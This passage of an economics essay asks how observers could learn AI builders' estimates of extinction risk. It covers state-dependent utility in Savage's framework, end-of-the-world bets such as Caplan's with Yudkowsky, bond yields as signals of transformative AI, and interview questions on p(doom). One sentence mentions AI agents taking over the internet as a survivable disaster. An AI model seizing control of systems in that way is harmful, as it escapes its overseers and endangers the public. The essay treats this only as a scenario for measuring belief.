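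- If nothing would matter to him without her, he won't give up a cent for a prize that he receives only if she dies. An observer who follows Savage must conclude that he thinks her death is impossible.
- If he would become more cautious with money, his bets contradict one another. He might prefer a $100 prize on some event with a 10% chance to a $100 prize on her death, and reverse his preference when the prize is $9.

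An observer can at least tell from the third husband's bets that something is wrong. The first two husbands bet with perfect consistency, so their choices show no sign of the mistake.

Savage replied that the prizes should include the circumstances, so that "$50 and she survives" and "$50 and she dies" count as different prizes. Baccelli objects that the theory would then need the husband to rank impossible bets, such as one that pays "$50 and she survives" even if she dies. Tsakas (2023) reports in *Belief identification by proxy* that Savage admitted "the problem is serious" and said he would live with it "until something better comes along".

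### Why choices alone don't fix probabilities

The difficulty extends to every choice a person could make between bets. Suppose there are two possible states of the world, with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂, and a bet brings results worth u₁ in the first state and u₂ in the second. Its average value is

μ₁u₁ + μ₂u₂.

Each probability appears only multiplied by a utility. So an observer can replace μ₁ with any other probability ν₁ above zero and multiply every utility in the first state by μ₁/ν₁ without changing the product. The same works for the second state. Every bet keeps its average value, so the person's ranking of bets stays the same.

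Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralyzed and who privately puts his chance of recovery at 10%. Suppose someone offers her a bet that wins $300 if he recovers and loses $20 if he doesn't. Here are two descriptions of her:

| Chance of recovery | Value of $300 if he recovers | Value of losing $20 if he doesn't | Average value of the bet |
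|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | −20 | 30 − 18 = 12 |
| 30% | 100 | −25.7 | 30 − 18 = 12 |

The second description divides all utilities in the first state by 3 (30%/10%) and multiplies those in the second by 9/7 (90%/70%). Both descriptions imply the same choice on this bet and every other, so the observer could not learn which one is true from any number of bets.

Suppose that AI, if built, will either be catastrophic or go well. One builder puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. Another puts it at 30%, but cares a third as much about the loss in a catastrophe and 9/7 times as much about the gain if all goes well. The differences cancel out, so the two builders will agree on whether to build and on every bet about the result. This is the general form of the identification problem, so watching more of a builder's choices need not reveal their risk estimate.

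Both descriptions predict the same behavior, so the difference between them doesn't matter to an observer who only wants predictions. Some theorists dismiss the difference for this reason, but it matters to someone who wants to use another person's beliefs in her own decision. Tsakas gives the example of an investor who may want to know what a property expert really believes about prices, whatever the expert does with his own money. A legislator might likewise want to combine AI builders' knowledge of the danger with her own view of how much danger is acceptable, and she can't do that without separating their estimate from their values.

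### Imaginary odds, and acts that change the real ones

One way to separate them is to ask people how they would choose if the odds were different. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983), Schmeidler, Karni and Vind require a person's actual preferences to agree with those they would have under a hypothetical set of probabilities.

Suppose the husband who would enjoy money half as much without his wife puts her chance of survival at 80%. In his actual bets, a dollar paid if she survives is worth as much to him as $8 paid if she dies, because 0.8 × 1 is eight times 0.2 × 0.5. An observer who ignored his grief would infer that he puts her chance at 8/9, or 89%. If he is then asked to imagine that her chances are even, a dollar paid if she survives is worth $2 paid if she dies, and only his feelings about money can explain that ratio. Dividing 8 by 2 gives odds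 of 4 to 1, which matches his actual estimate of 80%.

According to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, the result of the 1983 method depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probability, so the method doesn't guarantee a unique answer. A version that Karni and Schmeidler had proposed two years earlier does. Baccelli stresses the deeper difficulty that nobody can choose between having one belief and having another. The observer therefore has to take the husband's word for what he would do, which makes the method much more like an interview than a bet. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution must use more than choices.

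The economist Jacques Drèze, who printed Aumann's letter as an appendix to his own work on the problem, looked for a solution in acts that change how likely events are. In a later paper, he imagined a sailor about to cross the Atlantic who may meet a storm. The storm could cause minor damage or bring down the mast, and taking on a volunteer crew would make losing the mast less likely.

Suppose someone promises the sailor $1,000 if he suffers minor damage and $500 if he loses the mast, and the promise is worth the same to him whether or not he has the crew. The crew shifts probability from losing the mast to minor damage, so the promise keeps its value only if $1,000 after minor damage is worth as much to him as $500 after losing the mast. The observer now knows how the sailor's valuation of money changes between the two states, and can use ordinary bets to work out how likely the sailor thinks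 each one is. New information can be used in place of the crew when the crew can't affect the outcome. For example, a crew can't change a storm's path, but tomorrow's forecast will change the sailor's estimate of whether he will meet the storm.

Drèze conceded that the conditions for a complete separation would fail in many situations, perhaps most. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, adds that even a person who can influence every state may not reveal her beliefs. If her acts always change the probabilities of two states in the same proportion, an observer still can't tell those two states apart. He also objects that the method recovers only her beliefs about what would happen given each act, when the observer wanted her view of the world apart from her own efforts. This objection is less troubling for AI, since the danger depends on what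 builders do.

Drèze's method can't show how likely AI builders think extinction is, because it needs prizes that are worth something in every state. Builders would otherwise seem to be ideal subjects, since they take many steps meant to change the risk, including the delays of 2026. But after extinction every prize is worthless, which puts all of us in the position of the husband to whom nothing would matter. No promise of money can be worth as much to a builder after extinction as after survival, unless it is worth nothing in both. Imaginary odds fail for the same reason. They can show that a builder has no use for money after extinction, so his refusal to bet on it doesn't mean he thinks it impossible. They can't show how likely he thinks it is.

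Tsakas has a cleverer method, which fails at the same point. Suppose the paralyzed man has an even chance of getting an experimental drug or a placebo, and his wife doesn't know which he got. She cares a great deal whether he recovers, but once she knows that, she doesn't care which pill he took. The observer can therefore trust her bets about the pill when each bet counts only if he recovers, or only if he doesn't. Say these bets show that she puts the chance of a placebo at 20% if he recovered and 60% if he didn't. The overall chance of a placebo is 50%, so she must put his chance of recovery at 25%, since 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%. Her estimate of his chance of recovering on the placebo, which is what she believed before the trial, is then 0.25 × 20%/50%, or 10%.

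Bets are a poor way to measure how likely a builder thinks extinction is, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. They could still work for disasters that people survive, such as the takeover of the internet by AI agents that Amodei described.

### A bet on the end of the world

The economist Bryan Caplan found a way for a pessimist to profit from being right about extinction, by paying the pessimist first. In January 2017 he gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI beyond human control hasn't ended the world before January 1, 2030. The world counts as not having ended if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface.

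It looks as if Yudkowsky should accept only if he thinks the chance of doom by 2030 is more than 50%, because he gets $100 for certain and pays $200 if the world survives. But he also gets the use of the money for 13 years. If he discounts future money at a rate r a year, apart from any fear of doom, he breaks even when

p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³/2.

| Yearly discount rate, after inflation | Risk of doom by 2030 at which the borrower breaks even |
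|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

A patient person who accepted the bet for the money would have to think doom by 2030 was about 50% likely, but an impatient person could accept it without fearing AI. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030.

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on the post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the world ends. His question undermines even the figures in the table. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 3% after inflation, he would owe about $147 in 2030, and in a catastrophe he would repay neither the bank nor Caplan. The bank loan would be better whatever he believed about AI. The bet makes financial sense only for someone who can't borrow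 more cheaply elsewhere.

Yudkowsky had another motive for the bet, which he hoped to lose. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, so he thought it would be useful to have Caplan bet on the world's survival. He warned that the bet did not "necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance".

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announces a second bet on the same terms. Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. This bet is more informative because the wait is under four years. At a discount rate of 3%, Colburn breaks even at a risk of about 44%, so patience matters much less. But the bet is also an expensive loan, at about 19% a year or more, and anyone who can borrow for less would do better to do so.

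Caplan added that he had never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thought they obviously would if they took their view seriously. This is a fair challenge to people who are nearly certain of doom within a few years, but a weak one to people with less extreme estimates. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the world ends within four years, and borrows $10,000 at 5% interest after inflation. She will owe $12,155 if the world survives, so on average she expects to repay $9,724. Most people would turn down a loan that left them $276 ahead on average but gave them an 80% chance of owing $12,155 after they had spent the money.

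A bet's payout can be worth less to the winner even if nobody dies. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. At these odds, his side breaks even in dollars if the chance of such growth is 20%. But that growth would probably make everyone in the bet much richer, so an extra dollar would matter less to them. If it mattered half as much, MacAskill's side would need a 33% chance of winning to justify the stake. An observer who inferred 20% from the odds would therefore underestimate how confident they had to be.

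### What interest rates can show

Bond markets are a much larger version of Caplan's bet, since a person who lends money for 30 years loses it if the world ends first. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued, in a post they later developed into an academic paper, that real interest rates should show whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon. People have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer or to be dead. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) explains that borrowers would then have to offer higher rates to attract lenders. But 30- to 50-year real rates were low, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or the markets were badly wrong.

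Even if the markets are right, a high rate couldn't tell us whether investors were hopeful or afraid. In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is roughly

ρ + γg + δ,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and γ is risk aversion as in Jones's models. Take ρ as 1% and γ as 1. With 2% growth and no danger, the rate is 3%. If investors come to expect 10% growth, it rises to 11%. If they expect 2% growth and an 8% chance of extinction every year, it also rises to 11%.

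Lower risk estimates would be hard to detect in interest rates. Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade is about 1% a year. If every investor shared it, interest rates would rise by only about one percentage point under this formula, and they move by that much for many other reasons.

To see how investors react to news about AI, Andrews and Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields moved by economically large amounts, mostly on long-term bonds, and on average they fell. Yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds all stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means the releases led investors to expect less growth, to think extreme outcomes such as extinction less likely, or both.

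In theory, news of a better AI model should raise interest rates whether investors foresee abundance or extinction, but *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes the fall in rates as robust. Investors might have become less certain about the future and saved more as a precaution, which would push rates down even if they feared AI more than before. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, also casts doubt on the idea that the falls simply reflect lower hopes for growth.

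Newer theory makes bond yields look even less useful. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, whose model lets people differ instead of treating all investors as one. When AI automates most human labor in this model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares grows from 6% to over 20%. Maresca advises caution in using long-term yields to infer what markets expect from AI. If he is right, investors could expect AI to transform the economy soon despite the low rates that Chow and his co-authors noticed.

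Bond yields also reflect the beliefs of all bond traders, and AI builders are a tiny fraction of them. Even a perfect reading of the market would therefore not reveal Amodei's or Altman's estimate of the risk.

### Asking directly

The obvious alternative is to ask people what they believe. Economists long avoided this because people lose nothing by answering inaccurately, but in 2004 the economist Charles Manski made an influential case for it. He argued that the same choices can fit many combinations of expectations and preferences, so researchers should ask people for their expectations as numerical probabilities and analyze the answers together with their choices. Surveys had shown that ordinary people were willing and able to give such probabilities about matters like their own income.

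Researchers who ask people for probabilities often pay them more the closer the stated probability, q, is to what happens. For instance, a researcher might pay $100 × (1 − q²) if an event doesn't occur and $100 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if it does. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% then expects to earn the most by saying 20%. Baccelli notes that state-dependent utility causes problems for payments of this kind. With extinction, the method fails completely, because only the payment for the event not occurring could ever reach anyone, and that payment is largest when q is 0. A builder who cared only about the money would say that extinction was impossible, whether he believed the risk was 1% or 90%.

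So an interviewer has to rely on answers that earn no reward for accuracy, and AI executives have reasons to distort theirs. A high risk estimate can make a company look candid and its product look powerful. A low one can reassure investors and give less evidence to people who later sue. These motives push estimates in opposite directions and probably change with the audience, so no fixed adjustment can correct for them. Jacob Coxon's report that senior people express stronger fear in private suggests that public estimates may be too low, but it is only one person's account.

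A good interview could still find out much more than the usual question about p(doom), which leaves people to decide for themselves what counts as doom and whose AI causes it. It would ask separately about the estimate, the cutoff and the counterfactual:

| What the interviewer wants to know | A question that would ask for it |
|---|---|
| Risk estimate | "If development continues as you expect, how likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2040?" |
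| Acceptable-risk cutoff | "Suppose nobody else could ever build this, and you knew the exact risk of extinction. What is the highest risk at which you would go ahead?" |
| Counterfactual | "If your company closed tomorrow, how likely is it that someone else would build the same thing, and how risky would theirs be?" |

Amodei's 25% figure could mean several things, so the interviewer should repeat the first question for lesser disasters and for the builder's own AI. The second question uses imaginary odds, as Schmeidler and colleagues' method does, so a builder can answer it without revealing any forecast.

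Aaronson's two figures of 2% show how easily listeners confuse the answers to the first two questions when an interviewer doesn't keep them apart. The cutoff may also depend on the benefit, so it is worth asking separately about an AI that brings only wealth and one that doubles lifespans.

The order of the questions matters too. A builder who has just put the risk at 20% will be reluctant to name a cutoff of 5%, so the interviewer might vary the order from person to person and compare the answers. Interviewing many employees anonymously would weaken their motive to protect the company. The interviewer could also ask for forecasts about the next year or two and check them against events, to learn whose estimates of the larger risk deserve attention.

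Conduct can then be used to check the answers. Suppose a builder puts the risk from her own AI at 20%, names a cutoff of 5%, and says that a rival is 90% likely to replace her and would run a 30% risk. By the rule from the first section, a cutoff of 5% means that she values success at 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Building is then worth 0.84 to her and stopping 0.76, which fits her decision to build. If she had put the chance of a replacement at only 50%, stopping would be worth 0.87 and her answers would not explain her conduct. The interviewer could then ask why she builds. Her salary or a wish to take part might be the reason, or she might have distorted one of her numbers. An executive could rehearse consistent answers, but he would have to keep them consistent with everything his company did afterwards.
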